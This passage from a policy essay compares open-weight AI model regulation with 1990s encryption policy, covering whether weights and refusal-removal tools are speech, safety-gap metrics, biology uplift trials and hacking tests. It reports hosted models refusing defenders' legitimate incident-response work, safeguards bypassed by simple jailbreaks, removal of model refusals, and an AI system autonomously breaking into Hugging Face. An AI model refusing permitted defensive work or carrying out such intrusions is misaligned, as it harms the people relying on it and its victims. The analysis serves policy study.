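The Act probably doesn't cover the removal of refusals. A refusal limits what a model will answer but doesn't control access to a copyrighted work, since anyone can download the weights. The Act also applies only to people who act without the copyright owner's authority, and many developers of open-weight models license users to alter them. Congress would have to write a new law, which it could base on this one. The new law would need a wider research exemption than the 1998 Act has, because researchers can find out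 how durable a model's refusals are only by trying to remove them.

### Files for printing guns

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files that let people make guns with a 3D printer, relying on the same munitions rules that had once covered encryption. The company sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban while the case went on. The majority reasoned that the company's loss would be temporary if it won, whereas files released in the meantime would stay online for ever. It didn't decide whether the files were speech. One judge dissented and cited *Corley*, as Rozenshtein (2024) notes in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*.

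The majority's reasoning would help a government delay the release of a model, because nobody can recall published weights either. But it helps only while a case is pending. In 2018 the government settled with the company and agreed to let it publish the gun files. Several states then sued to stop the release, and New Jersey passed its own law against distributing such files. Mark and Scher include more recent rulings on gun files among those where judges sided with the government. The judges in these software cases disagreed about whether software is speech, but they agreed that the government had good enough reason to regulate what software does.

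### A research paper and a removal tool

A paper that explains how refusals work and why they are easy to remove is ordinary scientific speech. Even the State Department's lawyers found it hard to defend licensing Bernstein's paper. A ban on such papers would target what they communicate, so strict scrutiny would apply. Courts have sometimes let the government act against people who published instructions, but the Second Circuit pointed out that the courts did so because those people were advising readers to commit crimes. Altering one's own copy of a model generally isn't a crime.

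The source code of a removal tool is also speech under *Junger*, but under *Corley* Congress could still restrict it for what it does. The comparison with DeCSS is imperfect, though. The Second Circuit likened DeCSS to a burglar's key because the studios owned the films and had locked them, whereas someone who removes a model's refusals is changing a file they are entitled to have. The government would instead have to justify restricting the tool by the danger to third parties.

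Preventing a pandemic is a much weightier interest than protecting film sales, but a tool that removes a model's safeguards is further from the harm than DeCSS was. Running DeCSS on a film immediately bypassed the studio's protection, whereas running a removal tool produces a model that will answer more questions, which the user may want only for writing violent fiction. A ban that applied equally to security researchers, novelists and terrorists might well burden more speech than necessary. It would be easier to defend if it covered only people who supply the tool for harmful purposes, though they seldom disclose those purposes.

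### Why weights are the hardest case

Model weights contain a great deal of information, although people don't read them directly. When a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on open-weight models in 2024, a group of civil-society organisations and academics warned that courts might find export controls on weights unconstitutional. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) stated more directly that the First Amendment constrains the government's ability to limit the publication and use of open models.

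Rozenshtein, a law professor who generally supports open models, replied that people have no general right to distribute weights. He argues that source code is speech because programmers use it to communicate with one another, whereas weights mainly serve to run a model. Even an expert can't learn what weights mean by looking at them, and has to run the model or analyse it with other software. That puts weights closer to object code, which Judge Fletcher left out of her ruling. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights*, treating the sharing of weights as conduct, not speech.

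Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. A padlock isn't speech, even though the best way to teach someone how a new one works is to hand it to them. If conveying information about itself made a thing speech, everything would be speech, including a kick in the shins. The Second Circuit had already answered Kerr in a footnote, writing that code differs from a padlock because it uses a notation that humans can understand. This supports treating source code as speech, but not weights, which humans can't understand in that way.

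Yet the best argument for protecting weights comes from the same opinion. The judges wrote that a novel written entirely in 0s and 1s would have the same protection as one in English, however few people could read it. A compressed copy of an encyclopedia is also unreadable without software, and a government that banned it because of its articles would plainly be restricting speech. Weights, too, store facts and sometimes whole passages from their training text. But software turns the compressed file back into one fixed text that somebody wrote, while a model produces new text for every prompt. Weights therefore seem more like a machine that writes than like a book, though the question is close enough that a judge could reasonably disagree.

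Researchers also study weights as data, for instance by comparing an altered model with its original to see which weights contributed to the original's refusals. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment may protect scientific data, but argues that people mainly use weights to run models. That is surely true of most people who download an altered model, but it would be a poor reason to deny the file to a laboratory that uses it for research.

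He allows two exceptions. If someone distributes weights mainly to make a political point, restrictions on doing so would have to pass intermediate scrutiny. A ban on weights might also violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game on the grounds that its object code isn't speech. In 2024 he thought this second exception mattered little, because most people used closed models or reached a model through the cloud, and so didn't need the weights. It matters more now because many cloud services run open-weight models, and those services need the weights even if their customers don't.

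In *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold (2026) of TechFreedom, a think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects what models write because of users' right, as Americans, to receive information whatever its source. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't make a man return a postcard before it delivered Communist propaganda to him. Barthold also argues that the government can't get around this right by cutting off the supply. In 1959 the Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and the public would have had fewer to read. If this reasoning applies to models, a ban on weights restricts speech even if the weights themselves aren't speech.

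Barthold also argues that a company makes editorial choices, like a newspaper's, when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails. If training a model to refuse is an editorial choice, then removing the refusals looks like one too, and whoever removes them has a claim to the same protection. A law that required developers to keep certain refusals would also dictate what editors leave out. The argument could therefore be used to challenge the milder proposals for regulating open weights as well as the bans.

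Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and the parties later settled. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect output as the amplified speech of the person using the model. They also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, but not the weights, because engineers write, read and discuss the algorithms. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, another version of their paper, claims only "some degree of protection" for algorithms or outputs. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, and Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume that the protection is strong.

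### A paid service

Speech is no less protected when people pay for it, as they do for newspapers. But a company that sells access to a model without refusals is also running a business, and governments regulate how businesses operate.

In 2000, the Second Circuit let regulators require the sellers of a currency-trading program to register. The sellers had told customers to follow the program's buy and sell signals "with no second-guessing," so the court found that the First Amendment didn't protect the program's intended use. An AI service that carries out a cyberattack for a customer resembles that program, but one that answers questions doesn't, because the customer reads the answers and decides what to do with them.

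Requiring such a service to check who its largest customers are would therefore be safer in court than giving it a list of subjects it must not discuss. Even customer checks have limits. If a rule made people give their names before a model would explain how nerve agents work, which any encyclopedia explains, a judge might well compare it to the postcard requirement.

### Permission before publication

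American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional.

Courts are strictest when the government tries to stop a particular publication. In 1971 the government asked the Supreme Court to keep the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Under the standard Mark and Scher take from that case, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a federal judge found the danger great enough and stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. A law that made researchers submit papers on model refusals for approval would have to meet this standard. So would a compulsory form of the review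 for encryption weaknesses that the NSA was considering in December 2026.

Courts are more tolerant of licensing schemes that apply to everyone, as long as they have certain safeguards. Mark and Scher list four:

1. The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
2. Officials decide promptly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal. The applicant doesn't have to justify publishing.

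The old munitions rules, which set no deadline and allowed no appeal to a court, had almost none of these safeguards. Judge Patel's December 1996 ruling rested on their absence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported that Judge Fletcher's opinion likewise called for a short, fixed delay and a speedy appeal. So even Bernstein's victories didn't establish that the government may never license code, and a licensing scheme with fairer procedures might have survived.

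The fourth safeguard would be the main obstacle to proposals to test models before release. The approval system that Mark and Scher describe would require developers to show that a model is safe, as drug companies must for their drugs. If weights are speech, the government would instead have to show that the model is dangerous, and allow the release whenever the tests were inconclusive, which is the situation that worries people like Amodei.

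The government wouldn't need these safeguards if its rule ignored what a model communicates and regulated only the time, place or manner of a release. But Mark and Scher concede that a rule testing whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon may well be content-based and so face strict scrutiny. They think such a rule could still survive, and rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to teach even peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to prove that the groups in the case were planning an imminent attack. The precedent is less helpful than they suggest, because it concerned help given directly to named organisations, whereas someone who publishes weights gives them to everybody.

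Vagle advises including such protections whether or not weights are protected speech. The government would lose little by providing deadlines, clear standards and appeals if courts decided that weights aren't protected, and these could keep the whole system from being struck down if courts decided that they are. It would give up more by taking on the burden of proof, because it would have to allow the release of some models that tests couldn't show to be safe.

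### European law

European governments have more room to act than American law allows in the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information, but lets governments restrict it for reasons such as national security or preventing crime if the restriction has a basis in law and is "necessary in a democratic society." The European Court of Human Rights examines advance bans on publication very closely but does not presume that they are unlawful. The European Union also adopted its own rules against circumvention tools in 2001, to carry out the same treaty as the American Act. In a European court, a dispute over a licensing rule for weights would probably depend less on whether weights are speech than on whether the rule was proportionate to the danger.

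## Whether model capabilities differ in kind from encryption

Judging whether a restriction is proportionate requires knowing how large the danger is. People who reject the history of encryption policy as a guide to AI usually argue that a capable model can do a kind of harm that a cipher can't. In their view, a government might have good reason to fear a model with its refusals removed, even though fear of PGP was mistaken.

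### The argument

Encryption harms people other than its user mainly by hiding evidence of crimes committed by other means. A gang with encrypted phones still has to find its own weapons. A model can contribute to the crime itself, by explaining a step the criminal couldn't have worked out alone or, when connected to hacking software, by carrying out an attack with little human direction.

If this is right, the two technologies have different worst cases. Encryption can make every criminal harder to catch without making any of them more skilled, whereas a model could increase the number of people able to commit a serious crime. Better policing can't fully make up for that, since arresting the person who started an epidemic doesn't stop it.

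The distinction between models and encryption is less clear than it seems, because models aren't the first tools to give criminals what they lack. Libraries, search engines and chemistry teachers also supply knowledge, and hackers have shared ready-made attack programs for decades. The claim therefore has to be that models give far more help, to people with far less skill. That is a difference of degree, but a large enough one would justify treating models differently.

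Encryption can also be used to attack people. In 1996 two researchers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described how a virus could encrypt a victim's files so that only the attacker could restore them. Criminals later built the ransomware business on this idea and have locked hospitals out of their own records. Officials in the 1990s focused their campaign on wiretaps and said little about extortion, so they missed what may be the worst direct harm from strong encryption. But a ransomware attacker must first break into the victim's computers by some means other than encryption.

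Coin Center replies that both are general-purpose technologies. This is true but does little to resolve the question, because such technologies differ enormously in how much harm they can do, and governments regulate cars more strictly than kettles. A better reply is that officials once made alarming predictions about encryption too, which people could later check against counts.

### What police lost to encryption

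In July 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told senators that widespread encryption without key recovery would devastate the police's ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism. Less than three years later the government gave up key recovery and most of its export controls.

Early evidence suggested that he had exaggerated. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had supported the Clipper chip, and William Baugh, a former FBI official, collected criminal cases involving encryption. They concluded in 1999 that encryption had derailed some investigations, but that in most of the cases they knew of, investigators had still got the evidence they needed.

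Congress then told the federal courts to collect figures on encryption. Their annual wiretap report has since recorded how often officials encountered it and whether it kept them from understanding what they intercepted. For more than a decade encryption apparently never stopped them, until the report for 2012 recorded the first four failures. In 2013 officials encountered encryption in 41 state wiretaps and failed to get past it in nine. American judges authorised more than 3,500 wiretaps that year.

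After that, the number of wiretaps in which officials could not get past encryption rose steeply, from 101 in 2016 to 438 in 2019. That was roughly one in seven of the 3,225 wiretaps judges authorised in 2019. The most likely reason is that popular messaging apps had begun to encrypt everything by default, as WhatsApp did for about a billion people in April 2016. Freeh's warning was badly wrong for some fifteen years and then partly came true, once people got strong encryption without having to look for it.

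The wiretap figures can understate or overstate the harm encryption does to investigations. They miss cases in which investigators don't request a wiretap because they know they can't read the app's messages. But an unreadable message doesn't mean a lost case, because police also have informants, phone records and the suspects' own devices. The rate of violent crime in the United States fell by about half between the early 1990s and 2019, while encryption went from rare to standard on phones. That doesn't prove encryption harmless, but it makes it hard to argue that encryption devastated law enforcement in those years.

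In January 2018, FBI Director Christopher Wray said that the bureau had been unable to get into 7,775 devices the previous year despite having legal authority. He and other officials repeatedly used such figures to argue for built-in access. In May, the FBI admitted that it had greatly overcounted because it had drawn on three databases and counted many phones more than once. The Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

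The FBI's mistake can be explained without assuming that anyone lied. The FBI wanted a new power, outsiders could not check its data, and the mistake helped its case, so nobody caught it for months. Similar caution applies to the alarming results that AI companies publish after testing their competitors' models.

The record therefore supports checking predictions against measurements, as Coin Center's side would want. But it also shows that several years with little sign of a problem are weak evidence about later years. Someone who read the wiretap reports in 2011 would have concluded that encryption had no effect on wiretaps.

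### What a release adds

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If anyone can find a model's answer with a search engine in a minute, publishing the model adds almost no danger, however shocking the answer looks. Researchers can measure marginal risk only with a comparison group that has every tool except the model.

A model's marginal risk depends heavily on what it is compared with. A copy of GLM-5.3 without its refusals may add a great deal to what a criminal can do with a search engine, less to what they can do with a similar copy of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and nothing to what they can do with another such copy of GLM-5.3. A government that compares each new model only with the last one could find a small marginal risk every time and still accept a total increase that it would never have accepted in one step. If each release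 multiplied a criminal's chance of success by 1.1, the chance after ten releases would be about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10).

A related measure concerns the removal of safeguards in particular. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, work for the research organisation FAR.AI. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as a product:

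effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of test questions about hazardous biology that the model answers correctly. Compliance is how far it goes along with dangerous requests. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance grows when someone removes the safeguards. Filtering the training data lowers accuracy, while refusals lower compliance.

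The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

| | Accuracy | Compliance before and after removal | Product before | Product after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 70% | 5%, then 95% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 63 points |
| Weaker model | 30% | 5%, then 95% | 1.5% | 28.5% | 27 points |

The weaker model without its refusals scores about eight times as high as the stronger model with them. Removing refusals can therefore matter as much as underlying ability, and a government that looked only at ability would rank these two models in the wrong order. Once the refusals are gone, compliance can hardly rise further, so any additional danger has to come from more capable models.

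Dombrowski and colleagues applied the measure to five of Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more of the biology questions correctly. The original models tended to refuse dangerous requests and the altered versions mostly complied, whatever their size, so the safety gap widened as the models grew. The researchers tried only two ways of removing safeguards, used small sets of questions, and warn that other data might give different results.

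The formula also overstates the ability of weak models. The accuracy test offers four answers to each question, so guessing alone would score about 25 per cent. If the accuracies in the table came from such a test, the stronger model could answer (70 − 25) ÷ 75 = 60 per cent of the questions without guessing, and the weaker one (30 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 7 per cent. After the safeguards are removed, their products would be 57 and about 6 per cent. The weaker model would then be about a ninth as dangerous as the stronger one instead of nearly half as dangerous, so ability matters a good deal more once the scores are corrected for guessing.

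A wide safety gap also doesn't prove a large marginal risk. The gap measures how a model's answers change when its safeguards are removed, not how much they add to what a textbook provides. A model might have a wide gap because its safeguards block information available in any library. Even a person who has the right answer may be unable to use it.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment on whether people can act on what a model tells them. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks like those needed to build a virus.

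In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent of people completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not by enough to rule out chance. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower success rate) to 2.62 (a much higher one).

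The encryption debate of the 1990s lacked this kind of measurement. The result counts against the more frightening claims, because knowing what to do turned out to be different from being able to do it by hand. It probably also holds for the open models of late 2025 or early 2026, including copies with their refusals removed, since open-weight models are generally only a few months behind hosted ones.

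But the trial doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, to ten people, the result would not have been statistically significant. The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025, which are now well over a year old. It doesn't show how much a current model would help someone with a biology degree, who already has the manual skills and may lack only the knowledge.

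### Hacking: tests of GLM-5.3

Computer attacks need no manual skill, so a model that can explain how to carry one out can often do so itself. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. The company first gave access only to selected security partners, and published the weights later in August 2026.

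On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The model built a complete, working attack without human help in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of this ability (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

A success rate of 12 per cent may sound low, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 73 per cent of the time. (The true figure is probably lower, because some flaws may defeat the model however often it tries.)

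Fasano and colleagues also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in the comparison. But others have confirmed the more important finding, that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated it the best open-weight model at hacking. In tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

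These results weaken the case for concentrating on safety-removed copies. In the invented example above, removal multiplied compliance by 19. If simple tricks already get past the safeguards at least 64 per cent of the time, removing the safeguards can multiply an attacker's success by at most 1.6. GLM-5.2 was a similar case, since CAISI found that its safeguards allowed help with developing attacks. For hacking with these models, Z.ai's decision to publish mattered much more than any changes others made afterwards, and a rule against altered copies would leave most of the danger in place.

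Reassuring test results can go out of date quickly. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 hacking tasks called ExploitBench. The model never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. But by then GLM-5.3 had come third on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai ran that comparison itself, so the result deserves some caution, but Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion.

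The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees the same trend over a longer period. It estimated that the leading open-weight models from January to September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models at hacking, and that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind.

### What attackers have done so far

By early October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but this is weak evidence that the model had not been used in one, because victims can rarely tell which model an attacker used.

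On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sees many incidents that never become public, said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were taking software that security testers had written to automate practice break-ins and pairing it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

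The agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. Yet it also described "an uplift in capability." The two statements are compatible if the uplift lies in speed, thoroughness and cost. An automated attacker tries every possible way in, adjusts immediately after each failure and works without stopping, so within minutes it may find a forgotten password that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. Its activity is also conspicuous, which for now makes it easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

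This supports the view that there is no difference in kind. Attacks that a diligent administrator could have stopped with well-known precautions are an old sort of attack, however many there are. It also fits the NCSC's earlier assessment of the years to 2027, which predicted that AI would make existing methods more frequent and more damaging but wouldn't create new ones. That prediction has been about right so far, whereas Freeh's prediction about encryption took fifteen years to come even partly true. This is a reason to take the NCSC's later warnings seriously.

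Those warnings have become stronger. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents at the start of November, although experts had not yet seen attackers exploit flaws nearly as fast as companies were finding them. On 1 December the agency announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the agency's advice to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. If open models stay four to seven months behind, a model with this ability may become available for anyone to download between April and July 2027.

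The NCSC's account mentions cheap open models but doesn't specify whether attackers had removed the models' refusals, and with a model like GLM-5.3 they would hardly have needed to. Criminals do use altered models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found people on underground forums trading advice on using them for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. But no one has shown how much of the recent rise depends on altered models.

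### The break-in at Hugging Face

People on every side cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the company's own account is more useful than most arguments based on it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack carried out from start to finish by an AI system. The system used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. It then stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend, reaching a limited set of internal datasets.

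Software that uses AI to sort security alerts gave the first warning. Staff then had to reconstruct the intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, and wanted AI models to read it. They first tried hosted models, which meant submitting the intruder's real commands and attack code. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so they blocked the requests. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused "a large part of that work."

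The staff switched to GLM-5.2, running on the company's own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They didn't yet know what had attacked them. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack came from a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

Hugging Face identifies the model it used as Z.ai's own release of GLM-5.2, not an altered copy. So the investigators needed a model that would handle attack code and that they could run privately, but they didn't need one with its refusals removed. They were lucky that GLM-5.2's safeguards against handling attack code were weak. If Z.ai had trained the model to refuse as firmly as Fable did, and had found a way to make the refusals permanent, GLM-5.2 would have been no use to them either.

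Hugging Face draws a more modest lesson from the episode than Coin Center does. It advises other organisations to choose a capable model and set it up on their own machines before an attack, but says this isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A provider could also vet defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them, much as the export rules of the 1990s let banks use strong encryption. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, giving it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws. However, a company that has just discovered an intruder may not have time to be vetted.

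The attack is evidence that model capabilities differ in kind from encryption, because no human directed its thousands of steps and no encryption program has ever broken into a company on its own.

### Who gains more

Encryption protects people as soon as they install it, whether or not anyone else does, and criminals' use of it doesn't weaken that protection. This is the main reason its spread did more good than harm, but AI models don't protect people in this way.

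In hacking, attackers and defenders use the same ability to find flaws. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, security specialist Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that defenders should have the advantage. He says they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software, so they can check it before release. He adds that skilled attackers have less to gain because they could already break into any organisation they chose. Saxe admits that an open model can be made more useful to criminals than a closed one by removing its refusals and training it further on attacks, but he still wants American companies to publish more weights.

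Saxe's argument is good for software companies but weaker for a hospital or small firm that runs old software and has nobody to update it. The skilled attackers he discusses are also only part of the problem. The NCSC describes automation that lets ordinary attackers work at a scale that once needed many people. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to run unsupervised. Both men could be right, since Saxe is describing how the contest between attackers and defenders may eventually turn out.

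In biology the two sides aren't doing the same work, and defence takes far longer, as Amodei points out.

| | Encryption | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| What wrongdoers gain | Hidden messages, and a way to lock a victim's files | Faster, cheaper and more persistent attacks | Possibly, expert help they couldn't otherwise get |
| What defenders gain | Protection as soon as they install it | A chance to find flaws first, if people then install the fixes | Faster research, but years of testing and production |
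| Measured effect | No blocked wiretaps until 2012, 438 in 2019 | A marked rise in attacks since September 2026, nearly all preventable | No significant help to novices from mid-2025 models |

### Findings that would show a difference in kind

For biology, the most useful evidence would be a repeat of the trial by Hong and colleagues, again using harmless tasks, but with a current open-weight model whose refusals had been removed. A trial of the same size could detect a tripling of the success rate, from about 7 to 20 per cent. Such an increase would mean that the model supplies what novices lack, which encryption never did. If the model helped people with some training but not novices, that would be nearly as worrying, because there are many biology graduates.

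The NCSC's descriptions of hacking suggest how to tell a change in kind from a change of degree. It would be a change in kind if attackers with open models broke into well-maintained systems through previously unknown flaws, or if people without skills did what only intelligence agencies had managed before. If attacks kept multiplying but still exploited neglected passwords and missing updates, the change would be one of degree. That would also be true if damage levelled off once organisations took the precautions they already know about, and the autumn of 2026 would then look like a bad period of adjustment.

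To show that altered copies help attackers more than the originals do, a study would have to compare attackers who use each. The difference might be close to zero for hacking if the original model refuses almost no hacking requests. It could be large in biology, where a developer's refusals may be firmer.

Some developers of open models already accept that they can't wait for damage to appear before acting. Thinking Machines, which has published two models, acknowledges in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that the risk of misuse is real. The company says it considers both whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, and stages its releases so that defenders can prepare.

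The harm from encryption grew gradually, as investigators intercepted more messages they could not read, so a government that had misjudged it could have seen the figures rise and reconsidered. Hacking has so far been similar, with many separate attacks that agencies can count. Harm from engineered epidemics would not build up this way, and the first one recorded might itself be the disaster. Biological risk therefore has to be measured before a model's weights are public, through trials of what the model enables people to do.

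## Which points in the supply chain a rule can reach

Only the developer can have a model tested before anyone else has the weights. After publication, a government has to turn to the websites that host the weights, the companies that run the model for customers, the programmers who write tools for removing refusals, and the users.

### The developer before release

In the United States, federal testing of new models is voluntary. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit a model for a 30-day security review before release, and states that it does not create a licensing requirement for models. The White House then wrote a framework for these reviews but doesn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026),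 companies submit closed models under the framework, which explicitly does not restrict open models once their developers have released them.

The nearest precedent for the review is the 1981 arrangement under which cryptographers could send their papers to the NSA before publication. Both depend on voluntary cooperation. A large American company has reasons to cooperate, since it wants federal contracts and has seen what the government can do to a competitor. On 26 June OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes. Moonshot has no such reasons, and a company that dislikes the review can decline to take part.

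An earlier rule was compulsory but left out open weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the Commerce Department's control list for the first time. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than almost any model had used at the time. Published weights were exempt, and developers did not have to notify the government. The encryption rules made similar exceptions, first for books and, after 2000, for source code whose author had emailed the government.

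This exemption made some sense, because a licence can keep a secret file from going abroad but can do little about a file that is already public. However, it also let a developer escape the control by publishing the weights, which made them available to the very people the rule was meant to keep them from. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how it would have worked.

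The EU's AI Act has imposed binding duties on developers of new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties also apply to foreign developers who offer a model for download in the EU. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from most of the paperwork, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and the exemption doesn't cover models with such risk. Their developers, whether the models are open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks, test the models against attacks and report serious incidents.

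The duties fall on a model's "provider", and someone who alters a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the alteration is very large. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would have to retrain one on about 183 billion to reach the threshold. The heaviest retraining in that study used 305 million, about a 600th as much, and removing refusals generally takes even less.

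The threshold was meant to spare small companies that adapt a model from having to document all of it, and it suits that purpose. But it also means that probably none of the thousand or more accounts in the 10a Labs census would count as a provider. The Act regulates the company that trained the model to refuse, but does not, at this point, regulate the person who removed the refusals.

China is stricter with companies that offer AI to the public. They must pass a security assessment and register the model before launch. Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 registered models by the end of 2025. But these rules govern services inside China, and they haven't stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights for the rest of the world.

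A rule at this stage can succeed if the government has power over the developer. Nobody can train a model like Kimi K3 single-handedly, the way Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, so almost every developer of a leading model is a company with a business to lose, as Netscape was. But most developers that publish their weights answer to the Chinese government, so the US government would have difficulty enforcing such a rule on them.

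### The site that hosts the file

In 1994 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began distributing PGP from its server. To stay within the export rules, it asked people to confirm that they were in the United States or Canada and were citizens or permanent residents. Copies were soon on servers in Europe. MIT had complied with the rules, but a single false answer could defeat the check completely.

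A modern site could ask for a passport before allowing a download. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse. The check would also identify only the people who received the first copies, and any of them could repost the file for others to download without a check.

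Hadley's proposed duties for websites that store models would apply after someone has uploaded a file. The EU's Digital Services Act has a general rule of this kind, under which a website can become liable for illegal material if it learns of the material and leaves it up. But a model without refusals isn't illegal in itself, so a complaint about one would usually fail unless some other law banned that model.

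Hugging Face would probably comply with a clear rule, as it already removes some models. Uploaders could evade the rule by describing the file differently or moving it to another site, as they did after earlier takedowns. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that a business can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. This makes the adapted models much harder to find than a piece of equipment.

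### Companies that run models for customers

In the 1990s, people ran encryption on their own machines, so there was no exact counterpart to a company that runs models for others. The closest was a telephone company under the 1994 wiretap law. Its customers had no access to the wiretap equipment, just as people who use a hosted model have no access to the host's filters.

The Trump administration has repeatedly considered regulating Chinese models at this point in the supply chain. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the White House discussed an order in 2025 that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at the same models. Officials who feared the effect on innovation blocked both proposals,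 but others revived the discussion after Kimi K3 appeared.

None of these proposals had become a rule by the autumn. In August Axios described the question as far from resolved. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had neither banned the models from the commercial market nor blacklisted their developers over distillation. In late November the two House committees were still only recommending restrictions. The proposals therefore did not prevent an American cloud company from hosting a Chinese model, whether its refusals were intact or removed.

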